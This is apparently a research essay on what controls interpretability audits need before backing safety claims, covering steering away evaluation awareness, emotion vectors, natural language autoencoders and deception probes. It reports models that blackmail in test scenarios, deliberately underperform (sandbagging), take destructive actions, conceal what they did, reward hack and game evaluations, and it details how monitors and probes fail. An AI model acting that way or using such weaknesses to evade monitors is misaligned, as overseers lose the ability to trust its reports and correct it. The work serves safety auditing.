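Chat software wraps each turn in special tokens that mark where it begins and ends. A probe can read one of these template tokens or a token of the text itself, and the choice affects what it learns. Think of an activation as the sum of a part that depends on the current token, w, and a part that attention has brought from earlier tokens, c. If a researcher subtracts the activation on "yes" from the activation on "no", the result is

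(w_no − w_yes) + (c_no − c_yes).

The first bracket concerns the two words, regardless of the question. At the end-of-turn token, w is the same in both texts, so it cancels and leaves only information from the preceding text. Von Klinski and colleagues compared their own detector, which reads the end-of-turn token, with a "yes"/"no" probe built from answers to "Are you a helpful AI?". The "yes"/"no" probe scored 0.549, close to chance, on the role-play data with separate instructions.

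In the table of lie detectors, the AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.899 when the researchers switched from plain statements to chat format. They also moved the reading position from the last token of the statement to the end-of-turn token, so these two figures do not show how much each change contributed.

Probing at a template token does not rule out confounders in the text, because attention can carry information about a prompt's layout to its last token as easily as information about its purpose. The probe's position also affects what it picks up. Just before the answer begins, it can pick up the prompt and the model's preparation for a reply. At the end-of-turn token, it can also pick up what the model wrote.

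Averaging over tokens weakens a signal that appears in only a few of them. If a five-token lie in a 100-token answer raises the probe's score by 2 on those five tokens, the average rises by only 0.1. But Heidari and colleagues found that in Nemotron3-49B, the last token separated evaluation from deployment only in the earliest layers, while the average also separated them in the middle layers. An analyst who read only the last token would wrongly conclude that the information had disappeared by the middle layers.

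### How Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness

Steering tests whether a direction changes what the model does, which seems to avoid these problems, but the vectors Anthropic used to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave contradictory results. Anthropic includes steering experiments in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned responses in safety tests before its release, but more than 80% of the time it mentioned that it was being evaluated. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, SAE features related to evaluation became more active during the later stages of training. When Anthropic steered along these features and along contrasts such as "the following is a fiction scenario" against "a real scenario", the model commented on the testing less often.

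Anthropic compared several evaluation-awareness vectors with random controls in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, inhibiting a vector called "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced remarks about testing. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. Even with steering, Opus 4.6 misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without steering.

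Anthropic also used an activation oracle, an auxiliary model that interprets activations, to estimate awareness that the model did not put into words. Ivanov reports that the estimate was very high without steering and substantially lower with it. This helps check whether the vector acts on its target, although the oracle could be sensitive to the same confounders as a probe.

A planted behaviour allows a more direct test, because the researcher knows how the model should act in deployment. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model on documents stating that it adds type annotations to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering suppressed the evaluation awareness and made the model act as if deployed. The method can therefore work, but a particular audit still needs controls to establish whether it worked for the intended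 reason.

### The book on the shelf

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a model with public weights. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* describes the results, but it is an AI-generated news summary of the team's own post, so the details are less certain than in a first-hand account. The team used a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone, and added steering vectors at all layers at once.

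Some of the control vectors came from sentences unrelated to testing. One contrasted "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with the same sentence about the top shelf, and it changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector contrasting evaluation with deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to frequent remarks about being evaluated and no blackmail. Effects could also reverse as the steering became stronger.

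This result makes the change in behaviour weaker evidence that the vector worked by removing evaluation awareness. It doesn't prove Anthropic's conclusion wrong, and the team thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming. The shelf vector may happen to overlap with the model's representation of tests, or GLM-5 may be so close to a tipping point in this scenario that many disturbances can push it either way.

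Anthropic's random control vectors had little effect, while the shelf control vector did affect GLM-5. These results are compatible. Suppose activations with 4,096 dimensions vary mostly within 100 of them. A random vector has about 16% of its length in those 100 dimensions, while the difference between the activations for two real sentences lies mostly inside them. At equal length, the sentence vector therefore moves activations about six times as far along the dimensions the model is sensitive to. This makes random vectors an easier control to beat than vectors built from unrelated sentences.

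An earlier result by Nguyen and colleagues deserves a second look in this light. They told Llama-3.3-70B to answer questions about hazardous knowledge badly on purpose, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with SAE features related to deception, testing or multiple-choice answers recovered at most 25% of the loss. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and reaching that level from 15.6% counts as a recovery of

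(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) ≈ 22%.

The emoticon feature did almost exactly as well as guessing, and the best feature brought accuracy to only about 26%. Any disturbance that stopped the model from deliberately choosing wrong answers could have this effect without restoring its knowledge. Telling the model in the prompt that it was in deployment recovered 83%, which guessing cannot explain.

### Norm matching and the number of controls

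Adding a longer vector changes the model's activations more, so a fair control must have the same length, or norm, as the vector under test. The two shelf sentences differ by one word and may give a short difference vector, while sentences about testing and conversation may give a long one. If the lengths are 2 and 8, multiplying both by 0.5 gives vectors of length 1 and 4, and the control looks harmless because its vector is only a quarter as long.

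Heidari and colleagues rescale each direction to the typical size of the activations in its layer. They add

α · m · v̂,

where v̂ is the direction with length one, m is the average length of the prompts' mean activations and α sets the strength. As defined, that mean includes the first token. If the first vector is 100 times as long as an ordinary one, it adds a whole ordinary length to the mean of a 100-token prompt but only a tenth of one to the mean of a 1,000-token prompt. The same α could then correspond to different strengths in studies with different prompts. Comparisons within a study remain fair if every control uses the same m.

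Matching lengths also controls for an effect unrelated to direction. Normalization rescales the residual stream after the addition. If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, the original content shrinks to 71% of its former size in the next block's input. Additions at several layers can accumulate, and ten in the same perpendicular direction, each 30% as long as the activation, leave only 32%. Part of any steering effect may therefore come from weakening the information the model carries about its prompt.

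One random vector is too few to measure such effects. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* ran a quick replication with a single Gaussian control, a vector of random numbers. A power-seeking score rose from 19 to 33 with the original vector and to 24 with the control. The control's increase of 5 could be typical of random vectors or unusually small. If random vectors shifted the score by 0 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a single one would shift it by less than 5 points 38% of the time, and the original vector's increase of 14 would not be unusual.

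With the rank test used for null networks, a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, all with smaller effects than the tested vector. The researcher should rank the effects by absolute size because steering can move behaviour in either direction. A study that reports the strongest of several awareness vectors has to select among its controls in the same way.

A steering vector that outperforms its controls may still have different effects in other scenarios or models. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used a vector computed from 270 pairs of prompts at the last template token before the answer. Steering towards an automated grader made the model more misaligned in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly improved its behaviour in the blackmail scenario. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*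 (2025) found that effects also varied between models. Steering Qwen3 towards being unaware of a test doubled the rate at which it carried out some harmful tasks, while steering towards awareness raised the rate in other models.

Researchers can also change evaluation awareness by editing the prompt instead of adding a steering vector. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task affects awareness more than the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models. Editing the prompt has confounders too, but they are unlikely to be the same as those of steering, so an effect that appears with both methods is harder to attribute to the steering vector's side effects.

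## Which controls should an audit require before it makes a safety claim?

The controls an audit needs depend on what the developer wants to claim about the model. Few findings need every check described so far, and no developer could run them all before each release.

### What developers claim now

Anthropic presented its newest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on white-box analysis. Anthropic's other 2026 documents contain four kinds of claim that such analysis can support.

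Some safety claims are about what a model represents. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic cites interpretability as evidence that the model is aware that some of its destructive actions are transgressive as it takes them.

Other safety claims are about what a monitor can detect. *Section 4b*, which summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and used SAE features to flag signs of deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

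Anthropic makes causal claims too, such as that negative emotion vectors push Mythos Preview to stop and think before it acts, as well as claims of absence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

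Interpretability is only one input to the overall safety verdict. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the estimate at "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

### Emotion vectors and SAE features on Mythos Preview

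For the Mythos Preview card, released in April 2026, Anthropic used three tools to examine the model's internals. The first is a set of emotion vectors, which are directions for human emotions. Anthropic's original set covered 171 emotions and was computed from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The second is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, the SAE reads a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and Anthropic uses gradients to find the features that matter causally. The third is an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes an activation in words.

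In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) compared the tools Anthropic reported using for different incidents. For destructive actions, the card gives results from emotion vectors, SAE features and verbalizer descriptions. For two incidents in which the model hid what it had done, it gives SAE features and verbalizer descriptions but no emotion vectors. For failed tasks that ended in reward hacking, it gives emotion vectors but no SAE features. Readers therefore can't compare results from emotion vectors and SAE features, the two main tools, on the incidents where a cross-check would be most useful.

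The gap matters because the emotion results can be read in two ways. A "desperation" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. The vector might measure something like an emotion that drives the cheating, or it might measure being stuck with few options left, a situation people usually describe in emotional language. If the second reading is right, a monitor for desperation would miss any dangerous situation that people don't describe emotionally, such as calmly covering up a mistake.

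The best evidence for the second reading is a comparison that works as a control. Steering towards negative emotions such as paranoia made the model deliberate more and act less destructively, but steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait, did the same. So the effect is not specific to emotions. Peiris also points to a case where vectors for hope and satisfaction became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. This is weaker evidence, because people are often satisfied with incorrect proofs too.

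Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the two concealment incidents. If the vectors stayed flat while the SAE's concealment features were active, emotion monitoring would miss this behaviour, though emotion vectors could still have a causal role elsewhere.

### Activations in plain language on Opus 4.6

Verbalizers are easy to read but hard to check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the kind that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards texts that let the reconstructor recover h. The score is

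1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the mean activation, and the finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers rescale every activation to length one, so massive activations can't inflate this score through sheer size, as they do for some SAEs.

The text can score well without being true. The researchers found that NLAs often make false statements about the passage the model is reading, and that more training did not reduce the rate. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. A reader can check statements about the passage against the passage itself, but has no reference for checking statements about the model's beliefs.

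To measure evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe them, and flagged the transcript if a grading model found awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. They reported several controls:

- **Ordinary use.** The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
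- **Grader.** Two authors graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.
- **Realism.** Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the flagged share or left it unchanged.
- **Steering.** Steering towards evaluation awareness raised the flagged share in all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it.

The first control is the most useful, but its sample is small. With 2 flags in 50, the true rate in ordinary use could be from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a 6% rate may not differ from ordinary use at all. The any-of-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly marked 0.1% of descriptions as showing awareness, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999^50). Agreement of 97% on 186 descriptions can't establish an error rate that low.

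The realism edits also changed the layout. In the printed example, a chemistry question loses its lettered options and becomes a chatty message, which is the same difference that confounded Devbunova's standard probe. The verbalizer may also have had a shortcut in the steering experiment. If the researchers recorded the activations with steering on, the verbalizer received the added vector directly and could have described it whether or not the model's beliefs had changed.

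The method also misses cases. In a blackmail scenario, it found less awareness of being tested than Opus 4.6 openly expressed. If a remark about being tested takes up 1% of a long answer, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it about 61% of the time (0.99^50). Sampling can't fully explain the misses, because descriptions of tokens right next to the remarks did not mention awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

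The paper also tests the tool on a planted fault. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint, where previous work had located the relevant feature. NLAs at two thirds of the model's depth, the depth used for the Opus 4.6 NLA, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Auditors looking for an undiscovered fault would not know the right layer beforehand. The paper reports neither a null model for the awareness measure nor a second NLA trained from a different random seed.

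### Published standards of evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about human-like faults such as deception. Behavioural evidence establishes how often a model does something in a stated setting with a stated scoring method. Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour has a harmful effect, such as misleading people, and usually requires human participants. Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour occurs, and requires interventions and tests of other explanations. Their example of good practice is a study in which researchers found a direction for refusal and removed it. Several models then stopped refusing harmful requests, and the researchers confirmed that general abilities hardly changed.

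They match each level of evidence to the decisions it can support. Behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring or disclosure. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting deployment, and causal evidence suits safety arguments that must hold under new conditions.

Two of their experiments show how much a result can depend on procedure. When they rescored the same model answers with different judges and cutoff rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless text about unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. So a 5% rate after training on harmful data could come from fine-tuning of any kind.

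Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose a procedure that begins with a written requirement, for example that a model rating loan applicants must ignore gender. The auditor removes explicit mentions of gender from test profiles and computes a gender vector v from separate texts. For each profile, the auditor deletes whatever the activation h already contains along v and adds a chosen amount back:

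h′ = (h − component of h along v) + λv.

The model fails the audit if its ratings change, on average, by more than a set threshold as λ varies. In four simulated tasks, including court trials and medical diagnosis, this audit often revealed a dependence on protected attributes that rewording the prompts had missed. A vector built from unrelated sentences would show how much of the change comes from disturbing the model in any way. A pass applies only to the vector tested, since the model could encode gender in other directions.

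### Four kinds of claim and their controls

The table lists the controls for each kind of claim. "Published" means that a published proposal recommends the control for that kind of claim. "Inferred" means that the control follows from experiments in the earlier sections, but no such proposal recommends it. A dash means that the claim does not need the control.

| Control | Model represents X | Monitor detects X | X causes the behaviour | X is absent |
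|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and outlier checks | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Normalization checks | – | – | Inferred | Inferred |
| Null model | Published | – | Inferred | – |
| Format-matched data | Published | Published | Published | Inferred |
| Several control vectors of equal length | – | – | Inferred | – |
| Planted signals | – | Inferred | – | Published |
| Repeat runs | Published | Published | Published | Inferred |
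| Choices fixed in advance | Inferred | Inferred | Published | Published |
| Hand-checked graders | Published | Published | Published | Inferred |
| Test of general abilities after an intervention | – | – | Published | – |

The published entries come from Gupta and colleagues, with three exceptions. The null model comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, planted signals come from AuditBench, and choices fixed in advance come from Cyberey and colleagues.

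A claim that a model represents X needs matched data above all, because the claim fails if something that merely accompanies X explains the result. For example, a feature cited as evidence that Mythos 5 is aware that its actions are transgressive might instead respond to the commands themselves, such as deleting files. A matched test would give the model the same command with and without the user's permission. If the feature is equally active both times, it tracks deletion rather than transgression. The null model guards against a different mistake, which is crediting training with information that a random network would also preserve.

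A detection claim needs a detection rate and a false alarm rate, both measured on data like those the monitor will run on. For this claim, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the signal or whether a random network also contains it. Position checks still matter, because a monitor developed on text with a BOS token may fail when the deployed software leaves the token out.

To claim that X causes a behavior, the auditor has to change X and compare the effect with the effects of other changes of the same size. Measuring the effect once with the normalization scale frozen and once with it recomputed separates what a component adds to the residual stream from how it rescales everything else. Testing the model's general abilities shows whether the intervention merely damaged it.

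Claims that a model lacks a fault are the hardest to support. An audit must plant known signals before any filtering and test whether its method finds them, because a null model measures only false alarms, not missed detections. The audit should also check how its attribution method handles normalization, since attribution can make an important component, such as an entropy neuron, look inactive. Even then, the claim covers only faults that resemble the planted ones.

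### When almost every alarm is false

A monitor with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million transcripts contain real deception, and that a monitor detects 90% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

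or fewer than 1 in 100. Perfect detection would only raise this to 1%, because the false alarms come from the honest transcripts.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one honest transcript in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the developer would have to test the monitor on about 33,000 honest transcripts, even if it raised no false alarms. A benchmark with a few hundred examples can't distinguish a monitor with this rate from one whose rate is 50 times higher.

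A monitor can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. For example, it might cut the material for review from a million transcripts to about 10,000 and keep 90 of the 100 real cases. But nobody should treat a single alarm as evidence that the model deceived someone.

### Auditing a deception probe

Suppose a developer wants to state in a system card that a probe detects deception. The developer trained the probe on answers a model gave when told to be honest or dishonest, as with one of the probes Gupta and colleagues tested.

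The developer first defines the behavior the audit is meant to detect. Gupta and colleagues suggest one possible definition, a false statement that increases the model's reward while the model has access to the correct information. This definition excludes sarcasm and fiction. The developer also fixes the layer, token positions and alarm threshold using one set of prompts, and sets aside prompts with different templates for the final test.

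The developer next runs the position checks, scoring the probe again without the first token and special tokens, and then without the first principal component (PC1). A probe whose score drops a lot can still qualify, but its result depends on details such as the BOS token, which the deployed software must then reproduce exactly.

The probe fails the next step, which tests it on honest text that resembles deception, because probes trained this way flag most sarcasm and recited lines. The developer must drop the claim that the probe detects deception. They can narrow the claim to false statements made under orders, or retrain the probe on more varied data, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

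Say the developer retrains, and the new probe finds 180 of 200 planted lies. That is a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94% if the lies are independent. The developer then runs the probe on ordinary traffic, where the mix of texts matters. If it flags 1% of plain conversations but still flags 90% of role-play, and role-play makes up 5% of traffic, the overall false alarm rate is

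0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90% = 5.45%.

In the million-transcript example, that gives about 54,500 false alarms, and only one alarm in 600 is real. Reporting only the 1% figure would hide this.

The system card can now report the detection rate for each kind of planted lie and the false alarm rate for each kind of traffic, but these rates don't yet show that the model rarely deceives. Suppose reviewers read every flagged transcript and find no lies. If the probe detects 90% of the model's own lies, it would miss both of two independent lies 1% of the time. If it detects only 20%, because those lies are subtler than the planted ones, it would miss all of 13 independent lies about 5% of the time. And if it can't detect the kind of lie that the model tells, finding none puts no upper limit on how many the model told.

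### Does a monitor have to explain anything?

The pragmatic objection is that a monitor only has to work. Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind hold a similar view and judge tools by their performance on measurable safety tasks, not by how fully they explain a model. Gupta and colleagues give a technical reason to accept part of this objection. The best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best direction for controlling it, so a failed steering experiment doesn't discredit a monitor.

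The objection is right about detection claims, so the table doesn't require causal evidence for them. But they still need tests on matched data, because a monitor that relies on a confounder works only until the confounder changes. For example, if a probe recognises lies by their disobedience, the developer might not notice its failures in deployment, since its scores on the old tests would stay high. The objection also doesn't support stronger claims, because a working monitor doesn't establish that the model is aware of its deception, or that removing the monitored direction would make the model honest.

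### Time, caution and two kinds of error

Controls take time that a developer may not have before a release, but some take much less than others. Dropping the first token, shuffling labels or adding 19 control vectors mostly means rerunning existing software. Training planted models or a second verbalizer takes much more compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of NLA training took 16 specialised processors a day and a half, and a second seed would take the same again. Developers can build matched prompts and planted models between releases and reuse them, although they will have to retrain some of the planted models for each new model. If time still runs out, the developer can publish a weaker claim that needs far fewer controls, such as "the probe separated these two datasets" instead of "the model knows when it is being tested".

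A more serious worry is that strict standards could delay action on real dangers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence helped postpone regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that uncertain evidence can justify action, but nobody should describe it as settled. For example, a developer could pause a release because of a suspicious probe result without claiming to have found deception.

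This reply works because false alarms and false reassurance do different kinds of harm. A false alarm takes up reviewers' time and perhaps causes a delay, and repeated ones make later warnings less credible. False reassurance can put a dangerous model into use. Suppose that raising the monitor's threshold cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and the detection rate from 90% to 60%. In the million transcripts, this avoids about 9,000 false alarms and misses 30 more real cases, so it is worthwhile only if a missed case does less harm than 300 false alarms. That is probably true if the monitor is looking for rude answers, but almost certainly not if it is looking for attempts to disable oversight.

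An audit should require less evidence to investigate a possible fault than to claim that the fault is absent. One unreplicated signal can be enough to justify investigating. A claim of absence needs a measured detection rate, because people will relax other safeguards in response to it.

### When several methods agree

Perhaps no single method needs strict controls if several methods point to the same conclusion. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, while references to unrelated languages stayed near zero. The auditors suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but not the answers, and they found such examples when they searched the data. This is strong support for their explanation because the search could easily have found none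 and did not rely on the model's activations.

Agreement between two activation-based tools is weaker evidence, because both can respond to the same layout, first token or choice of prompts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about automated evaluators, which mostly come from one model family and may agree because they share assumptions.

Suppose a second monitor, also with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, checks everything the first one flagged. If their errors are independent, 81 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the remaining alarms are real. If both monitors react to role-play, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms are real. The developer can find out which situation applies by running both monitors on honest transcripts and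 counting how often they both flag the same one.
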